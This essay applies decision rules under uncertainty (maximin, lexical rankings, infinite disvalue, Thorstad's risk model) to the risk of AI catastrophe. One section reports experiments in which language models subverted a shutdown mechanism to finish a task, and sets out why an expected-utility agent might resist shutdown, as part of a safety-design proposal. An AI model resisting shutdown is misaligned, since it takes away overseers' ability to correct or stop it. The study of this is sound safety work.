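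The philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem for people who act on ranges of probabilities. Suppose you can say only that the chance of some event lies between 10% and 80%. One bet loses you $10 if the event happens and wins you $15 if it doesn't. Another wins you $15 if it happens and loses you $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range, so the permissive rule lets you refuse both, and maxmin expected utility requires you to refuse both if you apply it to each bet separately. Yet taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person with a single probability would always take at least one. The best reply is to choose a plan for the whole series of bets, but a government doesn't always know which choices it will face next.

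### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Because maximin forbids even tiny chances of catastrophe, its more careful defenders limit its use. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it made sense when the decision-maker had no reliable probabilities, cared little about gains beyond what the cautious option guaranteed, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

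In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a limited precautionary principle. In his illustration, one option gives you $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, risking it for an extra $50 seems foolhardy. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic.

Published estimates of doom differ so widely that advanced AI probably meets the condition about probabilities, at least for systems much more capable than today's. Existing models involve less uncertainty because evaluators can test their capabilities.

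People could hardly accept extinction, but maximin helps only if the cautious option rules it out. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end humanity, a world without advanced AI has the same worst case as a world with it, and maximin gives no reason to choose between them.

The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees even about climate, because following maximin there would greatly raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure has good reason to care about the gains from AI. Whether the condition is met also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban would sacrifice the whole benefit of 20, whereas a few months of extra testing might sacrifice very little. Gardiner's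 argument is therefore stronger support for precautions that sacrifice little than for a ban.

Many people in this debate disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is realistic. Like Jonas, who tried to exclude fearful fantasies, Gardiner needs a rough judgement of probability before he can recommend a rule that doesn't use probabilities. But a rough judgement is easier to defend than an exact number. Someone can reasonably be unsure whether p is 2% or 20% while being confident that it is more than one in a billion.

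### Objections to maximin and precaution

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin this person has to take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash.

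The example is decisive against using maximin everywhere, but Gardiner can answer that two of his conditions for using it fail here, because airlines have good accident statistics and the better job matters a great deal. Harsanyi would not have accepted this answer, because he thought a rational person always has some probabilities to work with, even if they are only guesses.

Other economists objected that maximin would appeal only to infinitely risk-averse people. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when there really are no probabilities, because it assumes that people are turning down odds they can judge. He accepts that the objection can work when the uncertainty is bounded. In the running example, if analysts knew that p was between 0.02% and 0.05%, deploying would be worth at least +19.94, but someone following maximin would still abstain.

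Maximin also doesn't account for safety improvements that leave the worst outcome possible. If researchers reduced p from 20% to 0.1%, the worst outcome would still be −100. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem, because evidence that lowers the top of the range from 20% to 10% changes the recommendation from abstaining to deploying.

Sunstein also argues that maximin could misdirect a limited budget. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on removing one of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for even the most likely hazards.

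Sunstein has long made a related objection to the precautionary principle, that its strongest form forbids the very measures it requires. Suppose the rule is to forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe until somebody proves it safe. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, so the rule forbids building it. But a ban might also cause one, by leaving people without the tools to stop a pandemic, pushing development towards less careful countries, or starting a war when one state tries to enforce it against another. Nobody can prove that a ban is safe, so the rule forbids the ban too.

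This is a good argument against any rule that judges one activity at a time, but precaution can still give an answer if a government compares the dangers on both sides. Suppose a ban carries its own risk of a loss of 100, which deploying would avoid. If that risk is at most 1%, the lowest expected value of the ban is −1, compared with −4 for deploying, so someone using maxmin expected utility still chooses the ban. If the risk could be as high as 5%, the lowest expected value of the ban is −5, and the same rule favours deploying, which supporters of precaution may not expect.

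### Sunstein and Tokson

Farber notes that Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has come to endorse maximin for some catastrophic risks. Sunstein gives AI as an example of real Knightian uncertainty, asking on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. Milton Friedman and other followers of Savage would reply that people's choices always reveal some probability. Sunstein answers that an economist could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

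Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. When regulators do face it, he wants them to ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, regulators would choose the first option because its worst-case loss is smaller, giving up a possible 5 units of gain to avoid a possible 1 unit of loss. That is reasonable only if the difference between −5 and −6 is extremely important, such as a matter of life and death.

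This amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works well when one side of the comparison is trivial, but with AI both the possible gains and the possible losses are large. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He admits that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases.

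Tokson (2024), a law professor, makes a more confident case for maximin in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare). He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He argues that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, and that waiting for precise figures could mean acting too late. He concludes that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin.

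Tokson also defends the estimates. He would multiply the probabilities of separate steps, such as building superintelligent AI and failing to align it with human goals, and he finds precedents for each. AI already exceeds human ability in many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't want, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. He acknowledges that none of these precedents closely matches the future event.

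He is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. But he relies heavily on a majority of AI experts giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and the better such estimates are, the weaker the case for a rule that ignores them. In the 2023 survey, only some versions of the question produced such a majority.

Tokson's example of a good precaution isn't really an application of maximin either. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later that month. Such requirements might make a catastrophe less likely, but the worst outcome would be the same because a catastrophe would still be possible. The case for the bill depends on reducing the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody knows exactly what that probability is. Maxmin expected utility fits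 that reasoning much better than maximin does.

### Belief and plausibility

These rules need a range, but experts usually give single numbers. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking them for more than one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, because two are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

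An expert's view of AI catastrophe can also be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6, and I is 3/6.

The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. Lohn also considers two groups of forecasters whose estimates, 0.1% and 25%, differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics might have had a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it. The forecasters weren't asked for triplets, so we don't know whether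 these were their actual views.

Lohn then combines the views of two invented experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%. If all of it is treated as ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and each one's evidence for it reinforces the other's. Belief rises to 0.32, and Plausibility is 1.

If instead all of it is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Lohn multiplies their numbers:

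- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst removes the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The combined figure of 4.2% is far below either expert's estimate because Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources who both provide strong evidence against catastrophe.

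AI experts have often read the same papers, so treating their estimates as independent would count the same evidence twice. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. With equal weights and no ignorance, it gives 17.4% for these two experts.

The table compares the results with the running example's break-even probability of 16.7%. It treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range of probabilities. Lohn warns that this is not always correct when experts conflict.

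| Reading of the experts' 15% and 20% | Belief | Plausibility | Compared with 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | Above |
| No ignorance, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 | Below |
| No ignorance, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 | On both sides |
| No ignorance, logarithmic pooling | 0.174 | 0.174 | Just above |

The same two statements can therefore support deploying, abstaining or neither. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of combination rules is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability. The brief also contains no rule for choosing an option based on the resulting numbers. Its practical advice doesn't require this mathematics, though. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how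 strong it is that it won't. A government could then tell whether an expert's low number reflects good evidence of safety or just a lack of evidence of danger.

### Stress-testing a policy

Researchers at RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, in which analysts look for a policy that works acceptably under many assumptions. As Farber describes it, analysts run computer models of several policies under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and find the policies that do well in most of them. They then search the results for the conditions under which those policies fail, redesign the policies to handle those conditions, and run the models again.

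A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose p is between 0.001 and 0.2, the loss from a catastrophe is between 100 and 1,000, and a safety test catches between 40% and 100% of dangerous technologies. The society plans to deploy the technology only if it passes the test. With a perfect test, the plan is worth at least +12. But if the test catches only 40% of dangerous technologies, p is 0.2 and the loss is 1,000, the plan is worth 12 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = −108.

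The plan is therefore weak when the test is poor, the risk is high and the loss is large. The society could add the condition that it will deploy only if the test catches at least 94% of deliberately planted faults in trials. If those trials are a reliable guide to real dangers, the expected value is then at least 0 across the whole range. However, the society would sometimes lack a good enough test and so abandon a technology that was almost certainly safe.

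The method helps people identify what they need to find out, which here is how good the test is. But the analysts still choose the ranges, and if they favour the policy that does well in the largest number of modelled futures, they are treating those futures as roughly equally likely. Robust decision making also needs a believable model of how each policy leads to its results. Climate scientists have such models for many questions, but models of how people might lose control of AI are much more speculative.

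### The guidance US agencies use

The US Office of Management and Budget has advised agencies on unknown probabilities since 2003, in Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. When scientists cannot say how likely different scenarios are, the circular allows agencies to present "a range of plausible scenarios" with whatever evidence might help readers judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion, agencies should consider more research before making a rule, especially when a large investment would be irreversible.

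Farber criticised this advice in 2022 for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards. He feared that agencies would treat catastrophic risks as marginal in their analysis because they couldn't quantify them. He wanted new guidance that mentioned robust decision making and a version of Hurwicz's rule, which requires an official to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider and decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. Farber likes this approach because it presents the main value judgement to elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in a technical model. He doesn't think any one method is best for every case, and would require agencies to explain which they used and why.

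The Office of Management and Budget replaced the circular in November 2023. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump told the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the one from September 2003. Cordes, who had reviewed the draft of the 2023 version, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the office returned to the older text. Farber's criticisms therefore apply to the current guidance.

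The circular may also matter less than it used to. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, without regard to their costs and benefits.

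## Whether extinction is infinitely bad

Nearly all the rules for deciding without a probability treated the loss from a catastrophe as finite. If the loss were infinite, a government would hardly need these rules, because even the smallest chance of extinction would outweigh any finite benefit.

People give four reasons for calling extinction infinitely bad. The future might be endless, no sum of money would compensate a person for certain death, humanity may be the precondition of all value, and some losses may be so much worse than others that nobody should ever accept them to avoid the lesser ones. Only an endless future would make the loss an infinite quantity. The other three reasons concern prices, dependence and moral priority, and each needs a further argument to show that the loss is infinite.

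### An endless future

If humanity could survive forever, and every century of human life were worth at least some fixed positive amount, the future would have infinite value and extinction would eliminate all of it.

Humanity probably cannot last forever. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that it will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Only premature extinction is a catastrophe, and the loss is the time between the early end and the latest possible one. That time may be extremely long, but it is finite. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, quotes the philosopher John Broome, who reasons that nothing that happens here can be infinitely bad because humanity and its planet are finite. People might leave the planet, but they could reach only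 a finite region of space.

Physicists could be wrong about this. Even a one in a billion chance that humanity could last for ever, multiplied by an infinite value, gives infinity. But the same reasoning applies to infinitely bad futures. One of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe is a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live very badly. If such a regime never ended, survival would be infinitely bad, and extinction would have prevented that. The expected value of survival would then include both plus infinity and minus infinity, and their sum is undefined. The essay *On infinite ethics* identifies the hard problem as how to rank infinite outcomes, and gambles over them, against each other. Even someone willing to let infinities dominate every decision needs a way to do this.

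### A price for certain death

Most people would refuse any sum of money in exchange for certain death. Broome argued in 1978 that this poses a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a construction project will kill exactly one unknown person in a city of a million. Each resident accepts $10 for a one in a million risk of death, so $10 million is enough to compensate everybody. If the victim's name is discovered before work starts, the victim will refuse any sum, and a project that passed the cost-benefit test now fails it. One person dies in either case, so Broome doubted that ignorance of the name could justify going ahead. But an analyst who valued every death at what the victim would demand would have to reject any project that was sure to kill someone.

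The victim's refusal to die for any sum of money is better evidence of the limits of what money can do for someone than of how bad death is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your life is worth 10 units of utility to you, death is worth 0, and no fortune could make your life worth more than 12.5. You would refuse any sum for certain death, because you could not use the money. You would also refuse any gamble with more than a 20% risk of death, since an 80% chance of 12.5 is worth only 10. Yet you would accept smaller risks for enough money, and death would reduce your utility by only 10 units. A person, or all of humanity, could therefore refuse to die for any sum even if the loss of utility would be finite.

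People's behaviour supports the view that extinction is finitely bad. The worker in Hansson's example accepts $400 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which someone who thought their own death infinitely bad could not do.

Broome's problem also applies less well to extinction than to a construction project. The project in his example is certain to kill someone, but nobody knows who. If an AI system has a 1% chance of causing extinction, everybody knows who the victims would be but not whether there will be any.

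### The precondition of all value

Another argument is that no benefit a government might pursue could outweigh humanity's existence, because people have to exist to enjoy any benefit. Jonas's ban on staking the existence of humanity rests on a similar idea.

Extinction would prevent all later benefits, but losing a precondition is only as bad as losing what depends on it. If a town's only theatre burns down, the town loses every performance it would have held there. If those performances had a finite value, so did the theatre. Breathable air and drinkable water are also preconditions of human life. If that gave each of them infinite value, nobody could accept a tiny risk to the water supply in return for much cleaner air.

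People also disagree about whether all value depends on humans. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if another species or an artificial successor replaced us, as long as it had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She also cites writers who think early human extinction would be good on balance, because of the harm people do to other animals.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse. That ratio is large but finite. If extinction were infinitely worse, a government would have to choose the war that kills 99% over a one in a trillion chance of extinction, as long as the survivors were sure to recover. Hardly anyone who stresses the importance of humanity's survival would accept that.

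### Losses that nobody may trade

Someone can also hold that humanity's survival takes priority over every lesser good without claiming that extinction is infinitely bad. Many people think about murder this way, and would say that no number of prevented headaches could justify a murder.

Counting future centuries cannot refute this view, because the view doesn't depend on how many there would be. But it is difficult to extend from certain losses to risks. Parents who would not sell a child for any sum still drive the child to the cinema, despite a small chance of a fatal crash. Refusing to trade away humanity's survival for comfort is easy to defend, but the argument against expected-value assessment requires refusing to let the chance of extinction rise by even one in a trillion, whatever the benefit, which is much harder to defend.

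### Minus infinity in the running example

If the −100 in the example of the technology worth +20 or −100 becomes minus infinity, the expected value of building is:

20(1 − p) − ∞ × p = −∞, for every p above zero

Abstaining is the better option if its expected value is 0. But a society that abstains could still die out from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, perhaps one that the technology would have helped to stop. That possibility gives abstaining an expected value of minus infinity too, so the method cannot rank the two options.

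Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, finds that infinite values violate two conditions besides continuity in a standard proof that rational people maximise expected utility. The first is that people should prefer a higher chance of the better outcome. If extinction is infinitely bad, a 99% chance of it is exactly as bad as a 1% chance. The second is that improving one of a gamble's prizes should improve the gamble. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of extinction, and otherwise one yields +20 and the other nothing. Both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the +20 makes no difference.

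Bartha credits the philosopher Edward McClennen with observing that this undermines the whole calculation, because the proof is what justifies ranking gambles by expected utility. A critic who gives extinction infinite disvalue, and then concludes from the expected values that society must abstain, is relying on a rule that is no longer justified.

### Pascal's wager

The earliest well-known calculation with an infinite value is the wager that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal proposed in the seventeenth century. Suppose there is some probability that God exists and gives believers an infinite reward. However small that probability is, trying to believe has infinite expected utility, and not trying has finite expected utility. Pascal concluded that reason requires us to wager on God. The argument from infinite disvalue has the same structure, but replaces the infinite reward of salvation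 with the infinite loss of extinction.

As Bartha explains, the philosopher Alan Hájek showed in 2003 that Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises. You could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. Even if you did your best not to believe, your expected utility would be infinite as long as there was some chance that you would end up believing anyway.

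Hájek's point applies equally to a ban on AI. Tossing a coin to decide whether to build AI has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as building it for certain. So does resolving never to build it, if there is a one in a million chance that a later government will change its mind. Even if AI were the only thing that could ever destroy humanity, abstaining would be worth 0 only if there were no chance of anyone breaking the ban.

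Another, older objection to Pascal is that he considered only one god. Perhaps a god exists who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe for the sake of a reward. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used this objection against what he called the catastrophe principle, a version of the precautionary principle that requires precautions even when a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, summarise his argument that, for all anyone knows, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For example, burning fossil fuels might destroy the climate, but giving them up might ruin the world economy and set off a nuclear war.

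A government could answer Sunstein's similar complaint about strict precaution by comparing the dangers on both sides. That comparison doesn't help if the losses are infinite, because a small chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a large one.

Requiring real evidence of danger before the principle applies would exclude far-fetched stories about nuclear war. But Turner and Hartzell point out that if the requirement is too strict, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was designed for.

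### Extinction as the first thing to compare

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a simple repair to Pascal's wager. Under his rule, when two acts might bring the same infinite prize, a person should choose the act more likely to bring it. Critics found this sensible but ad hoc, because it did not follow from any general theory of preference.

A lexical ranking provides such a theory. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches applied the idea to the precautionary principle in 2021. They give each outcome two utilities. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. A decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe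 and uses the second utility only to break a tie.

The table applies three methods to the running example. If extinction is a finite loss of 100, building is worth 20 − 120p, and abstaining is worth −100 times the chance that extinction happens anyway.

| Chance of extinction if society builds | Chance if it abstains | Loss of 100 | Infinite loss | Lexical ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | Abstain | Tie | Abstain |
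| 2% | 1% | Build | Tie | Abstain |
| 1% plus one in a trillion | 1% | Build | Tie | Abstain |
| 1% | 1% | Build | Tie | Build |
| 1% | 2% | Build | Tie | Build |

The lexical ranking satisfies every standard axiom except continuity, and it gives an answer in every row. To use it, a government doesn't need exact probabilities, only which option is more likely to end in extinction. Even that is disputed for AI, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to raise existential risk.

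Everyday risks are a serious problem for the lexical ranking, because almost anything a government does changes the chance of extinction by a tiny amount. An international airport slightly raises the chance that a deadly virus will spread, so under a lexical ranking no convenience to travellers could justify building one. Stefánsson makes the same point with the Large Hadron Collider. The biochemist Otto Rössler warned that the collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. He was almost certainly wrong, but nobody could justifiably be 100% certain of that. If his warning raised the reasonable estimate of the risk at all, the lexical ranking required physicists to abandon the experiment, however much they expected to learn from it.

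If we take the natural step of ignoring risks below some threshold, say one in a billion, one more warning from an unreliable professor could push an estimate just above it. A risk we had ignored would then suddenly outweigh every possible benefit.

Stefánsson shows that a vague threshold also causes problems, although it looks more reasonable. In the example, God offers to raise a country's income in exchange for a negligible chance of human extinction, and the government accepts. God then offers a little more income for slightly more risk. If the threshold is vague, such a small step cannot turn a negligible risk into a serious one, so the government accepts again. After enough steps the risk is plainly serious, and the government would rather return to where it started, whatever income it has gained. Its preferences are then circular, because it prefers each offer to the one before but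 the starting point to the last offer. It could avoid this by declaring both choices impermissible in borderline cases, but then it could not act at all.

*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Daniel Steel and Bartha, defends the lexical model on practical grounds and extends it to societies that face several catastrophes at once. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the society should minimise the expected number of them, which gives it a way to divide a budget. Steel and Bartha argue that the model can be a good enough approximation when nobody can specify the probabilities precisely, and that every practical model leaves out some unlikely events. Stefánsson accepts that someone using it might do better in some important decisions than someone attempting a full cost-benefit analysis. This is a fair defence of using the model to choose between a 5% and a 1% chance of extinction,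 but it does not help to decide how small a chance has to be before ordinary benefits count. Road safety, for example, would get only the money that could not reduce any catastrophic risk.

### Ratios of utility

Bartha had earlier proposed a different repair, which he used to defend Pascal. His relative utilities give no outcome a value of its own. They compare how far two outcomes, A and B, lie from a common starting point, Z. When all the values are finite, this is an ordinary ratio:

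(value of A − value of Z) ÷ (value of B − value of Z)

Let Z be the present situation, A extinction and B a ruined harvest. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad can say that this ratio is infinite. But the ratio between a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance is 2, so the first is still exactly twice as bad. For the same reason, the coin toss used to refute Pascal's argument is only half as good as wagering outright.

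Other philosophers had tried to get this result with infinite numbers that become smaller when halved. Hájek objected that there is always a larger such number. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω, something worth ω + 1 would be even better, but Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation. This objection matters less for extinction, because the claim that extinction is infinitely bad doesn't require it to be the worst outcome imaginable, and endless torture would presumably be worse.

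Relative utilities fix the comparison between two chances of extinction, but like the lexical ranking, they put everyday risks below any chance of extinction. A ruined harvest has no weight against a one in a trillion chance of extinction, because the ratio of the harvest's disutility to that of the chance is zero.

### Shutdown before coffee

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) uses a lexical ranking for a narrower purpose, designing AI systems that people can switch off. It starts from experiments in which language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a machine can't finish its task once it is switched off. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility therefore has a reason to subvert shutdown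 whenever finishing the task is worth more to it than obeying.

A larger penalty for disobedience only increases the amount of task success needed to outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose non-Archimedean utilities, which give up continuity, so that no amount of task success can equal the value of obeying a shutdown instruction. An agent with these utilities puts obeying that instruction before everything else, but it remains useful because it can do ordinary tasks when people want it to keep running.

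The proposal concerns what an AI system should prefer, not how bad extinction would be. It is also easier to apply than a lexical ranking of extinction, because an agent that has received an instruction can usually tell whether it is obeying. If designers extended the priority to every chance of missing an instruction, everyday risks would again cause difficulty. A household robot might refuse to fetch coffee from a room with a slightly weaker wireless signal.

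### Eight billion lives at $10 million each

If extinction has a finite cost, the value of a statistical life gives a crude estimate of it. Eight billion people at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times the world's annual output. A 1% risk of extinction would then cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of output. A one in a trillion risk would cost $80,000, and an airport could easily be worth that much. A technology with benefits of $1 quadrillion would break even at an extinction probability of 1/81, or about 1.2%.

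This figure is too high in the sense that most of the world's people could not pay the $100,000 each that $10 million per life implies for avoiding a 1% risk. But it also leaves out everyone who would have lived later, which makes it too low. How much that omission matters depends partly on whether the unborn count at all, which person-affecting views tend to deny, and partly on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

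### Thorstad's constant risk

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value of the future is therefore:

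V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1%, it is 999 centuries. The expected value is finite at any constant risk above zero, even if nothing else limits how long humanity could last, because the chance that humanity is still alive falls by the same proportion every century.

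The difference matters for AI because a person who expects humanity to die out soon anyway has less to lose from a gamble. Suppose a safe system would bring benefits worth one century of present human life. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, for someone who puts the background risk of extinction at 20% per century, but only 0.1% for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

Thorstad's main conclusion is that a higher risk of extinction does not make reducing that risk more valuable. In the model, surviving the present century is worth v + V, which equals v/r. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v. Cutting it from 2% to 1% adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.5v. People who warn that the risk is very high have therefore not shown that halving it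 is more valuable. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the background risk is high. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century, starting from 20%, is worth only about five ninths of a century's value.

Thorstad allows for the possibility that later centuries will be better than this one, since more people could live longer and happier lives. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000v when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore makes survival more valuable mainly for people who already think the risk is low.

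The most important reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in a time of perils, in which its power had outgrown its wisdom, and that the risk would fall sharply if humanity survived it. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
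|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the reply works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts both. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of humanity's stake in survival, so unity could make survival at most twenty times as important to it, and the reply needs a much larger reduction in risk than that. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered viruses blame technology. Every country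 would also prefer the others to pay for safety.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils. Nick Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other existential risk. If that is right, a safe system could be worth hundreds of centuries, but a catastrophic one would destroy a future that careful development might have secured. This possibility doesn't by itself favour either building advanced AI or waiting.

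Another reply is that nobody knows which model is correct. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* complained that academic critics such as Thorstad don't take this uncertainty seriously enough, and a simple calculation supports the complaint. Suppose you are 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and give a 10% chance to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and is followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v if you were sure that the risk was constant. Thorstad has good objections to the time of perils, but they would have to make it extremely improbable to bring the value back down to 0.1v.

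According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, he thinks that "we cannot entirely diminish the importance" of existential threats, but that some of the money now spent on them might do more good elsewhere.

Doubt about the model can even make the expected number of future centuries infinite again. If the risk started at 10% per century and halved every century, and nothing else could end humanity, it would have about an 81% chance of surviving for ever. If the risk were constant but unknown, with every value between 0 and 100% per century equally likely, the expected number of future centuries would also be infinite, although each risk above zero gives a finite number. The heat death of the universe would make both expected numbers finite. With the halving risk, the number would still be enormous. With the unknown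 constant risk, it would be only about 225 even if humanity could last for 10⁹⁸ centuries, because the chance of surviving n centuries would be 1/(n + 1), and the sum of these chances grows very slowly.

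## Very large losses at very small probabilities

A catastrophe with finite losses can still dominate a calculation, even if it is extremely unlikely. Häggström considers an AI model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, a terrible toll for a single product. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future. If the calculation includes them, the figure rises to 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive.

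Bostrom's less conservative estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations. Some of these estimates are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. Staying at home might also set one off, so anyone who took these calculations literally would have to choose between the two by guessing at differences in probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he isn't willing to forbid the release because of that calculation alone.

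### The dismal theorem

Häggström's example has one possible disaster of a known size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman considered a range of disasters that grow worse and rarer without end. He showed that together they can have infinite weight in an expected-utility calculation, even if each is finitely bad.

Weitzman used a standard formula in which an extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, the value of an extra unit is C^(−α), where α measures aversion to risk. When α is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much as it is today if consumption falls by half, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level.

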